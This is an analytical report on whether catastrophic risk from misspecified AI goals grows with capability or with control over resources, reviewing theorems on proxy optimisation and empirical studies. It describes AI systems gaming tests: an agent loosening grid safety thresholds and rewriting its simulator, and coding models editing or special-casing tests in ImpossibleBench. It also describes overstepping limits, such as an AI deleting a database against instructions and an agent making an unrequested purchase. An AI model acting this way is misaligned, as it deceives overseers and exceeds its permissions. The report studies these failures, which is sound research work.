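# Whether catastrophic AI risk grows with capability or with control over resources

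## What the question asks

AI safety is the study of how AI systems could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. One of the oldest concerns in the field is the misspecified goal, an objective that differs from what a system's designers want, whether they gave it to the system or the system learned it in training. Most such errors do little harm. For example, a video site with a slightly wrong objective might waste its viewers' time. Researchers disagree about whether what makes an error catastrophic is how capable the system is or how much of the world people have connected to it.

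Capability and control over resources are easiest to tell apart in extreme cases. A crude program with the authority to launch a country's nuclear missiles might do nothing more than compare radar readings with a stored pattern and fire when the match is close enough. It could kill millions of people in an afternoon without being able to plan, learn or hold a conversation. By contrast, a system that outperforms every living scientist might design a vaccine or a weapon within hours, but it would not affect the outside world if its only output were text that nobody acted on.

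Few people want to build the launch program. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that people should reject direct AI control of nuclear weapons whatever the benefits or safeguards. But the case is useful because the program would have enormous control over resources with almost no capability.

### Capability, resource control and power

Capability is how well a system achieves goals across a range of tasks when it has the means to act. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a philosophical account on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Stix and colleagues likewise define capability by what a system can do under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and enough resources. So the scientist system loses no capability when people ignore it.

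Some authors use the word "capability" differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, defines capabilities as the actions an agent can execute on its own with the tools and resources it has access to. This definition is sensible for an organisation auditing its software, but it makes the launch program more capable when an engineer connects it to the missiles. Capability then includes control over resources, so we cannot ask which matters more unless the two have separate names.

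Resource control is how much of the world a system's outputs can change without a person approving each step. The world here includes money, machines, infrastructure, weapons, accounts and audiences. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) similarly distinguishes "self-executive" systems, which make decisions, from systems that only make suggestions while a human decides. The distinction is blurry in practice, because an official who approves four hundred recommendations a day exercises little judgment over each one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even a text-only system has indirect influence when people rely on what it recommends, so the scientist example must stipulate that nobody acts on the text.

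Two further terms from Stix and colleagues help to break resource control into parts. An affordance is a tool, connection or opportunity through which a system can affect the world. A permission is what people have authorised the system to do with its affordances. In their example, a system may be able to reach a social media site and read posts but lack permission to publish, or it may have permission to publish but no connection to the site. What people use the system for also matters. The same military may use one system to transcribe old documents and another to help select targets, and the stakes are very different.

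Power is the ability to change one's surroundings, and both capability and control over resources contribute to it. A system can have great power in one area and very little in others. The launch program, for example, could destroy a city but couldn't do everyday tasks such as renting a car.

The four combinations look like this:

| | Low resource control | High resource control |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | A program that only plays chess | The launch program |
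| **High capability** | The scientist system whose text nobody acts on | An imagined research system that runs an AI company's experiments and trains its own successors with little review |

The chess program is an example from the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set out how it would manage severe risks. Anthropic listed a system trained only to play chess among those that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe. Such a program may beat every human at chess and still count as low in capability, because capability here means ability across a range of tasks.

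Real systems fall between the corners of the table. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", but only a "moderate capacity" for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge. Anthropic expects such systems to appear first inside major AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of later models. These systems are like those in the bottom right corner but less capable, and Anthropic still thinks their combination of access and moderate capacity could raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

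A system's place in the table can also change. People can deliberately hand it resources or decisions (delegation), or it can obtain resources or access that nobody meant to give it (acquisition). Stix and colleagues treat these as two separate routes to a state in which a malfunction or a wrong goal could end in loss of control. If acquisition is easy for a sufficiently capable system, the scientist example is misleading, because high capability would not stay paired with low resource control for long. If acquisition is hard, how much a system controls depends mostly on what people choose to delegate.

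### Goodhart's law and the misspecified goal

Suppose a call centre manager wants customers' problems solved. Solved problems are hard to count, so the manager pays clerks for every call they finish within five minutes. The number of short calls is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the manager wants. This works at first, because clerks who finish calls quickly are often good at solving problems. Then the clerks notice that customers with difficult problems cost them money, and they start hanging up on those customers after four minutes and fifty seconds. Scoring well on a proxy in a way that defeats its purpose is called reward hacking.

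The economist Charles Goodhart described the general pattern in the 1970s while writing about monetary policy. In its usual wording, Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The call centre example involves both disputed factors, capability and control over resources. A clever clerk who gets his cousins to ring in and hang up all day will distort the measure more than a dull clerk will. But if the same payment scheme governs an ambulance line, people will die even if the clerks aren't clever.

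The launch program also has a misspecified goal. Its designers want it to fire when an enemy attacks, but it uses a match between radar readings and a pattern as a proxy for an attack. If a flock of birds happens to match the pattern, the program fires, as its designers built it to. A bad proxy is enough to cause this failure, even if the program doesn't game it.

The question does not cover two other ways the missiles might be launched. A short circuit might fire them, which would be a malfunction, or an officer might order a launch for his own reasons, which would be misuse. Stix and colleagues give a harmless example of what they call "pure malfunction". When users asked two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, what a certain rare string of letters referred to, the models explained the word "distribute". No goal, right or wrong, explains that answer. In 2023, Anthropic treated misuse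 and systems that act contrary to their designers' or users' intentions as separate sources of catastrophic risk.

The question excludes malfunctions and misuse because counting either would bias the comparison. A short circuit does damage in proportion to what the circuit is connected to, however capable the software is, so counting malfunctions would favor the view that risk grows with control over resources. Counting misuse would favor capability, because a model that helps someone make a biological weapon needs no control over resources when that person does the physical work and provides the laboratory.

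Real incidents are not always easy to classify. Stix and colleagues mention an AI system that deleted an entire database after its users had told it not to modify the code, and Operator, an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without asking when the user had only wanted it to find the cheapest option. A goal learned wrongly in training, such as finishing the job whatever the user said, would explain either event, but so would a simple lapse. Anyone who cites such incidents as evidence about misspecified goals therefore needs an argument for reading them that way.

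### Three bars for catastrophe

"Catastrophe" can mean anything from a plane crash to human extinction, and an argument that holds at one end of that range may fail at the other. This report therefore uses three thresholds to separate catastrophes by size.

California enacted SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. Its threshold for catastrophe is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text. An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly has the same figures.

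Only the statute's figures are useful here. The statute applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and only to certain routes to harm, such as expert help with weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. It would not cover the launch program, though the program could kill far more than 50 people. Training computation is a rough stand-in for capability, so borrowing the law's scope along with its figures would assume an answer to the question. The legislators seem to have seen part of this difficulty, since they found that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

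Anthropic's 2023 policy defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". The financial figure is at least a hundred times California's. Under the policy, an AI model must also cause the harm directly, and the harm must be one that would not have happened without it. This excludes slower social processes in which AI plays an indirect part, though Anthropic called them important. The 2026 version is harder to apply. It gives no figures and refers instead to harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

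The **permanent bar** is human extinction or permanent loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki consider humanity permanently disempowered when it loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has no realistic way of regaining it, even if people remain alive and prosperous. They insist that permanence needs its own evidence. People live in many places and adapt to disasters, so they might recover even from a terrible event.

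Even the launch program may not clear this last bar. Stix and colleagues discuss an AI system that escalates a military conflict into mutual bombing, and they expect that in most cases the devastation would eventually be containable, or at least confined to part of the world. But they also give a nuclear winter that causes a prolonged collapse of agriculture as an example of existential catastrophe. Whether the launch program qualifies therefore depends heavily on facts about soot and harvests that have nothing to do with AI.

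### The two views

On the capability view, catastrophic risk from misspecified goals comes mainly from general, highly capable systems. Such systems can find ways to pursue a wrong goal that are harmful and that weaker systems would miss, and they may obtain what they need to do so even if nobody provides it.

On the resource view, the risk comes mainly from giving AI systems control over extensive resources, even if the systems are only modestly capable. A system with a wrong goal can do damage only through what its outputs can change, so Gary Marcus argues in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that the critical variable is "not intelligence but power, which often caches out as access".

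Both views have serious arguments behind them. Those for the capability view include a theorem about consequentialist objectives, which score a system by the outcomes it brings about. But people who say that risk "scales with" capability, or with control over resources, may be making any of three claims, and someone could accept one and reject the others.

Let H(C, R) be the expected harm from misspecified goals, where C is capability and R is control over resources. The marginal question is whether a small increase in C or in R would raise H more, given where the world is now. This means comparing ∂H/∂C with ∂H/∂R.

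Whether capability or resource control adds more to the risk depends on the current level of each. Suppose, for illustration, that harm equaled capability times resource control, with capability at 9 and resource control at 1. One more unit of resource control would then add 9 to the harm, while one more unit of capability would add only 1. If the two levels were swapped, capability would add more. Sienicki and Sienicki object to always multiplying such factors because it hides differences in how harm comes about. There are also no agreed units for either factor. It would be more practical to compare a realistic year's growth in capability with a realistic year's growth in resource control.

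One reading of the question is whether catastrophe could happen with either capability or control over resources close to zero. Taken literally, both factors are necessary, but in a trivial sense. A system whose outputs change nothing harms nobody, and a system with no capability does not pursue a goal, so any harm it does is a malfunction.

The useful question is how little capability and how little control over resources would be enough for a catastrophe, and the answer may well differ between the SB 53 bar and the permanent bar. It also matters when we measure them. A system must control some resources at the moment it does harm, but that doesn't mean people must have given it any. Defenders of the capability view will want to emphasize this point.

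**A claim about the total.** Finally, one might ask which systems account for most of the expected harm from everything people are likely to build and deploy. The answer depends on how many systems are in each corner of the table and how dangerous each one is.

This claim is easily confused with a claim about frequency. Suppose the world contains ten thousand simple controllers, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people, and one highly capable system with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of killing a million. The controllers would cause a disaster about once a century, ten times as often as the capable system. Yet the capable system's expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, compared with 10 for all the controllers together.

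## Why more competent pursuit of a wrong goal can be worse

A system that pursues a wrong goal badly will often fail. On the capability view, the same goal becomes more dangerous as the system gets better at pursuing it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the most exact argument for this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a designer must supply a minimum amount of information to make an objective safe for a sufficiently capable system, an amount they think is prohibitive in practice. They also hold that random behaviour is safe under their conditions, and that the risk therefore comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence".

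The argument concerns consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. A designer could instead score the system's actions directly, for example by training it to imitate people, but then the system would mostly do things people already know how to do. A system with a consequentialist objective may use any method that scores well, including ones the designer never thought to forbid.

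### The set-up

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the model with a utility company that uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, to maintain the code that manages an energy grid. An outcome is everything the agent later observes, including requests, data and logs. The true reward, r*, scores each outcome between −1 and 1 according to what the company wants. Nobody can write down everything the company wants, so the agent works from a proxy reward, r̂, based on the number of outages and whether the code passes periodic simulation tests.

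A policy is a complete way of behaving, and the environment, ρ*, determines how likely each outcome is under each policy. The agent learns the environment fully and then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

In the example, most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, and the outage count falls. To keep passing the simulation tests, it modifies the simulator. There is now a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout, even though the agent scores very well on both parts of the proxy. Once the company knew about this trick, it could patch the proxy to rule it out. But Marklund and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible tricks to list in advance.

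A catastrophe is defined by comparing the agent with two kinds of ignorance. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected result of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot whose joints follow the output of an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.

The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected result of fully optimising a reward function that contains no such information. If an untrained network scored a superintelligent robot's camera images, the robot would do everything it could to produce high-scoring images, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours. Marklund and colleagues expect V̄ to be close to zero and V₀ to be far above it. They place a safety threshold, V†, between the two and call performance below it catastrophic.

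The threshold is relative to the designer's starting point, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of deaths or dollars. A long blackout could easily meet the SB 53 threshold and still fall far short of the permanent threshold.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about. Average this over the environments that the agent might face, take the most attainable outcome, and call the result p_att. Theorem 1 states that if the fully informed agent is to do at least as well as V† on average, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

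(1 / p_att) × KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2))

Bern(p) stands for a coin that lands heads with probability p. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two coins are:

KL(Bern(a) ‖ Bern(b)) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The first coin represents how well the designer wants the agent to do, and the second represents roughly how well an arbitrary goal would do. The symbol σ̄ is the standard deviation of the result under an arbitrary goal. The proof needs the extra σ̄/2 because true rewards can be negative.

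Marklund and colleagues also prove a simple case that shows where the two factors come from. Every outcome is either safe, with value 1, or unsafe, with value 0. Each is safe with some small probability, independently of the others, and attainable with probability p_att. Let L be 1/p_att, say a million. We can generate the attainable outcomes by giving every outcome a random label from 1 to L, drawing one label at random, and counting only the outcomes with that label as attainable.

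The proxy is like a book with one page for each of a million labels. Each page gives the outcome that the proxy ranks highest among those with that label. The agent learns which label came up, turns to that page and produces the outcome written there. The designer had to write the book before knowing which page the agent would need, so a safe outcome has to appear on a good share of the pages.

With no information about the designer's preferences, the outcome named on a page is safe only at the low background rate. Raising the rate on one page requires at least as many bits as the KL divergence between the new rate and the background rate. Because outcomes are independent, information about one page doesn't help with another, so the bits required add up across pages. Because the KL divergence is convex, making some pages very good and neglecting others never takes fewer bits than treating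 them all equally. The total is therefore at least L times the number of bits required for one page.

The KL factor is the amount of information needed to specify one safe outcome with the desired reliability, and 1/p_att is roughly how many back-up plans the designer needs, because most outcomes will turn out to be unavailable.

### How large the bound is

If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and p_att is one in a million, the KL factor is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.33 bits. Dividing by p_att gives about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, the size of a small digital photo. In a world where each outcome is worth either 1 or 0, these figures mean that only about one outcome in 2,700 is safe. Even with such pessimistic figures, the bound is far from prohibitive.

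The table keeps V† at 0.5 and varies the other two quantities.

| V̄ + σ̄/2 | p_att | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One in a million | 0.3 megabytes |
| One in a million | One in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.01 | One in a billion | 0.3 gigabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | One in a billion | 21 gigabytes |
| 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion | One in a million | A million terabytes |

Rarer safe outcomes raise the bound only logarithmically. Even when V̄ + σ̄/2 is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the KL factor is just 165 bits.

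Marklund and colleagues have a case closer to the last row in mind. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the KL factor grows with the number of bits needed to identify any one safe outcome. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, seven bits are enough to pick one out, however long its full description is. For a page to require a terabyte, V̄ + σ̄/2 would need almost five trillion zeros between the decimal point and its first nonzero digit.

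There is an argument that safe outcomes could be that rare. If someone types letters at random, the chance of getting readable prose shrinks exponentially with the length of the text. Likewise, a terabyte of random data is almost certainly not the log of a working energy grid. If safe outcomes are as rare among all possible terabyte-long records as books are among random strings of letters, the very large numbers follow.

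Most of those bits would have nothing to do with the company's preferences. They would distinguish logs from gibberish, which the laws of physics and the design of the grid already rule out. The relevant figure is the share of safe outcomes among those that could actually happen to a grid, which could be one in a thousand or one in a trillion. Marklund and colleagues do not estimate this share, but their conclusion that the bound is prohibitive depends on it.

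The theorem gives only a minimum, and a designer might need far more information, so a small bound would not show that safe proxies are easy to write. A designer can also supply a lot of detail without getting it into the proxy. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) reports that when researchers asked a language model to design a reward function, an extremely detailed description of what they wanted often produced one no better aligned with their aims than no description at all. Still, if the bound is 0.3 megabytes, the theorem alone doesn't establish that the task is hopeless.

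### Independent preferences

The factor of a million comes from assuming that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. Real preferences about similar outcomes are related. For example, a company that dislikes a blackout on Monday will also dislike one on Tuesday.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives an example at the opposite extreme, in which a child, Alice, cares about exactly four features of a story: non-linear storytelling, scariness, moral lessons and rule-breaking. Given these features, a system needs only four data points to determine how she values every possible story. People can also hold one preference because of another. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), Miriam values being vaccinated because she values being free of flu. A system that modeled her reason could predict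 what she would think of many situations nobody had asked her about.

Marklund and colleagues prove a second theorem to address this limitation. They divide outcomes into cells so that all outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The bound has the same form, but p_att now refers to the most attainable cell. They argue that this may not help, because a cell may be no easier to attain than a single outcome within it.

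That last step assumes that, in any given environment, either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is, which the paper itself calls an extreme assumption. The cell "an ordinary year with no blackout", for example, contains an enormous number of different logs, some with a storm in March and some without. If March is dry, the agent cannot produce the logs with a storm, but it may well be able to produce one of the others. If the cell contains a million logs, and each is attainable with probability one in a million, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one is attainable is 63%. With the same KL factor as before, the bound then falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four.

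Defenders of the capability view can reasonably reply that a maximiser looks for the highest score, and some of the highest scores will be in strange cases where a simple summary of people's wishes goes wrong. Alice's four features might predict her reaction to every story ever written and still fail on a story engineered to score as high as possible on them. Structure in people's preferences reduces the information a designer needs, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining errors are harmless.

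*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of this worry that doesn't need independent preferences. In the paper's model, researchers accept a system if its values differ from human values in at most a fraction β of possible states of the world. The paper's example is a railway junction where two trains are approaching and a system controls two switches.

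| Switch settings | Human value | System's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system is right about three states out of four, but it will crash the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that if people value some states more than others but regard none as perfect, a catastrophic set of values can pass the test whenever β, the permitted error rate, is large enough to allow a single error. Twenty switches have more than a million possible settings, so β would have to be below one in a million to prevent this. The test can be looser when people regard many states as perfect.

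The result shows that such values could pass the test, but not that they are likely. A training process would have to be quite unlucky, or biased in a particular way, to make its one mistake about the crash. The theorem of Marklund and colleagues is more informative about likelihood because it concerns average performance, but it depends on the independence assumption.

### Goldilocks' law

If a perfect maximiser is dangerous, a designer might prefer a system that pursues its proxy less hard. Marklund and colleagues prove that this can work, in a result they call Goldilocks' law. The agent starts from P₀, a distribution spread evenly over the best uninformed policies. It then chooses a new distribution P that maximises

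λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

The number λ is the optimisation pressure. At zero the agent stays with P₀, and as λ grows it moves further from it in pursuit of the proxy. By the theorem, for any limit on the number of bits, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a positive λ for which the agent does better than V₀. This requires only that some uninformed policies have a chance of turning out better than others.

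The proof uses a proxy that is a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise, and λ measures how strongly policies are optimized for that proxy. At λ = 0, true performance improves with λ at a rate proportional to how much the starting policies differ in true value. This rate is positive, so optimizing slightly for the proxy improves true performance.

An invented example shows the shape of the curve. Among a million policies, 990,000 do nothing of note and have a proxy reward of 0 and a true value of 0.5. Another 9,999 are useful and have a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 0.9. The remaining policy exploits a loophole and has a proxy reward of 2 and a true value of 0.

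| Optimisation pressure λ | Average true value | Chance of choosing the loophole |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | One in a million |
| 6 | 0.80 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 69% |
| 15 | 0.003 | 99.7% |

Moderate pressure is clearly best on average, but even at λ = 6 the agent chooses the loophole 3% of the time. That rate might be tolerable if the result were a bad software release, but certainly not if it were human extinction. Goldilocks' law is only about averages, and it gives designers no way to find the right λ.

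A developer who increased optimisation pressure gradually might also get little warning. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes how strong optimisation can push a system out of the range in which a proxy tracks the goal, even if the proxy never appeared to fail under weak optimisation. One safeguard it discusses is to pick actions at random from a trusted set, which keeps the probability of a large error low. Cross and colleagues favour a related design, the quantilizer, which selects from the top share of actions rather than always taking the best one.

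*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether more optimisation of a proxy eventually does harm depends on how often extremely large errors occur in the proxy. If they are common enough, the highest proxy scores come mostly from errors, and further optimisation becomes useless or harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, in which extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors and optimisation remains useful. The relationship between the errors and the goal also matters. In one example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the largest errors occur exactly where the goal is lowest, so maximising the proxy minimises the goal.

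These results complicate the marginal question of whether a small increase in capability raises expected harm. Theorem 1 compares V† with the performance of an agent that knows everything about its environment, but it doesn't show how harm changes as an agent approaches that level of knowledge. On the Goldilocks curve, more optimisation pressure improves outcomes at first and worsens them later, so the effect of a small increase depends on where current systems are on the curve. Optimisation pressure also isn't quite the same as capability as defined earlier. A very capable system has low λ if its developers keep it close to a well-tested base policy, even though it could do much more without that constraint.

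### Fixed objectives and true maximisers

In the model, the designer sets the proxy before the agent learns anything about the environment. Marklund and colleagues point out that this is a poor approach. The designer could give feedback while watching the agent, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what the designer wants.

In the book analogy, if the designer can wait until the agent knows which page it needs, only that page has to be right. The minimum in the worked example then drops from 2.3 million bits to 2.3. This works only if the agent checks before doing anything irreversible and the designer can recognise a safe plan. Neither is guaranteed with a system much more capable than its designer, but these are different problems from the one the theorem describes.

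The state of the world may also reveal a great deal about what people want. In a follow-up paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that people have long arranged the world to suit themselves, and that they evolved to want things that were already there, such as oxygen. This link between the world and what people want is in tension with a condition of Theorem 1, that the set of results an agent could bring about is independent of the true reward.

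It is also unclear whether present AI systems are maximisers. Developers typically train a system against a reward, stop training early and then deploy the system with frozen parameters. Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective produced by modern development pipelines, but they concede that a frozen system is not explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective once people are using it. It might behave as if it were, and they leave it to future work to determine when such systems are safe. The theorem thus supports the conditional claim that designers should expect very bad results if a system comes to behave like a fully informed maximiser of a fixed and poorly informed proxy.

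### What the agent already controls

The energy grid example is also relevant to the resource view, although Marklund and colleagues do not discuss it in those terms. Unless attributed to them, the points in the rest of this section are inferences from their definitions and examples.

The utility company has already put its agent in charge of code that runs an energy grid, so the agent has a lot of control over resources from the start, and only its competence in using that control varies. The example can therefore show that competence matters when control is high, but not that it matters more than control.

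Whether random action is harmless also depends on the safeguards around the agent. Marklund and colleagues explain that an agent acting at random would need significant competence even to get a pull request, a proposed change to the code, accepted. But people or automated tests can reject a pull request. If the company let the agent's output control the circuit breakers directly, random output could cut power to a city. In their follow-up paper, Marklund and colleagues grant that there can be environments where random actions are likely to produce a very bad result.

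The mathematics does not rule this out either. V₀ is the value of the best uninformed policy, so it stays high as long as one such policy is safe. A missile launcher controlled by a random signal may well start a war, but V₀ would still be high because "never fire" is also an uninformed policy. To conclude that random behaviour in general is safe, Marklund and colleagues must also assume that all uninformed policies are about equally good. They expect this to hold in the settings they have in mind, and it is plausible for a robot lying on the floor, but it is false for the launcher.

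Control over resources also affects the gap between V₀ and V̄. Nobody acts on the text that the brilliant scientist system produces, so every policy available to it has the same results in the outside world. Optimising an arbitrary goal is then no worse than doing nothing, which means that V̄ equals V₀ and the system cannot cause a catastrophe. The two values differ only when a system's outputs can change things that people value, whether through delegated or acquired control of resources.

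In a related criticism, Marklund and colleagues' follow-up paper rejects a baseline much like V̄, the expected result of a maximally competent agent with an unrelated goal, because it is not obvious what such an agent is likely to achieve in a given environment. They replace it with a comparison between the world with no agent deployed and a course of events unrelated to human preferences. In one toy example, a grid of 48 by 48 squares, the first is worth about 7.8 and the second exactly 0, and an agent's result counts as more catastrophic the further it falls from 7.8 towards 0. In another example, from the computer game Minecraft, a catastrophe might be the loss of a city that a player has spent years building. By this measure, the loss of a Minecraft city and the ruin of an energy grid can be equally catastrophic, though the ruined energy grid is much worse for the rest of us because of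 what the agent was connected to.

The model of Cross and colleagues doesn't separate capability from control over resources either. It uses a single number, optimising power, for how far a system can shift the world towards states that it values. A system could have more optimising power because it is more capable or because it controls more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's earlier model, which Cross and colleagues build on, does include resources explicitly.

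Causing the disaster at the utility company takes competence only because the agent has to get past simulation tests and reviewers. Rewriting a simulator to hide a problem takes skill, and so does getting the change past a reviewer, but loosening the safety thresholds takes almost none. A crude program that could adjust the thresholds and count outages would loosen them within a few tries if it kept any setting that lowered the count. If the company removed the tests and reviewers, a much less capable agent could black out the same grid.

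## Whether more capable models pursue flawed goals more harmfully in tests

The theorem on consequentialist objectives is about an idealised agent, but researchers can also test real systems. They can keep a flawed goal fixed, vary the capability of the system pursuing it, and measure the effect on the outcome people wanted. In nearly all such tests, the system has controlled only a simulator, some text or a sandbox (an isolated copy of a computer environment). The results therefore show how far behaviour departs from the intended goal, but they provide very little evidence about damage.

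### Larger agents with the same proxy

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated environments by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a high reward. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these environments, trained each agent on a proxy, and then scored it on a true reward that it had never trained on. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

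| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Rewards high speed in place of short commutes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID outbreak | Gives health too little weight | No |
| COVID outbreak | Ignores political cost | Yes, suddenly |
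| Riverraid, an Atari game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No |
| Blood glucose control | Counts health risk but not the cost of treatment | Yes, without a sudden shift |

In one traffic simulation, the agent controls cars trying to join a highway from a ramp. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size learn to stop on the ramp instead. Average speed rises because the cars already on the highway, which are far more numerous, no longer have to brake. But the average commute gets much longer because the people on the ramp are stuck.

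The suddenness makes such failures hard to catch early. A developer who extrapolated from tests of small networks alone would not have expected them. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were also positively correlated, so a developer who checked the correlation might have been reassured. Pan and colleagues tried several automatic detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent, and each performed close to chance or worse on at least one task.

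They also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. Longer training eventually lowered true reward on the Riverraid proxy for smooth movement, although larger networks had not. More precise actions lowered true reward in the traffic task, and better observations lowered it slightly in the COVID simulation. But finer controls and better sensors are closer to affordances than to capability, so these two results are weaker evidence for the capability view than the results on network size.

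Two of the five falls in the table also depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the COVID simulation, the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It scored worse only because the true reward included the political damage from restricting people before they could see an outbreak. Many patients would prefer the larger glucose agent because it reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, even though it used more insulin and cost more.

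When the proxy happened to suit the true goal, more capable agents did better on the true goal. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger agents steered better, survived longer and scored more points, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start. All of these tests ran in simulators, so they could not have hurt anyone in the real world.

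### More optimisation and larger models

Chatbot developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise the chatbot for high predicted scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as this optimisation continues. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true ones. They then trained smaller reward models on its judgments to serve as proxies.

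The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, a measure of how far its behaviour has moved. The true score then follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the formula is d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

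This curve has the same shape as the one in Goldilocks' law, but the experiment separates optimisation pressure from model size. When Gao and colleagues compared a chatbot of 6 billion parameters with one of 1.2 billion, the larger one started with a higher true score and gained less from optimisation. Its true score peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and true scores. A larger reward model slowed the decline. The experiment therefore supports the claim that too much optimisation of a fixed proxy does harm, but not the claim that a larger model does more harm with the same proxy.

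Gao and colleagues compared only two model sizes, and they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which stronger models might do. The worst possible outcome in the test was a bad answer that nobody would act on.

Later work found the same rise and fall in newer methods that train a chatbot on people's preferences without a separate reward model, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes. In one such study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. A weak model can thus be more vulnerable than a strong one to a crude flaw in a proxy.

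### Coding agents and impossible tests

Current language models can do things that the 2022 systems could not, including rewriting the tests that developers use to grade them. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that a function should return 4, while the test accepts only 5. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, to stop if a test was wrong and never to modify the tests. A model could pass only by violating the instructions, so the pass rate measures how often models cheated.

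Researchers gave models 349 repairs to make to real software, with contradictory tests added. GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or that counted how often the test had called a function so that it could return different outputs for the same input. GPT-5 also created an object that counted as equal to any text.

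Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more, although in their tests Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Sonnet 3.7.

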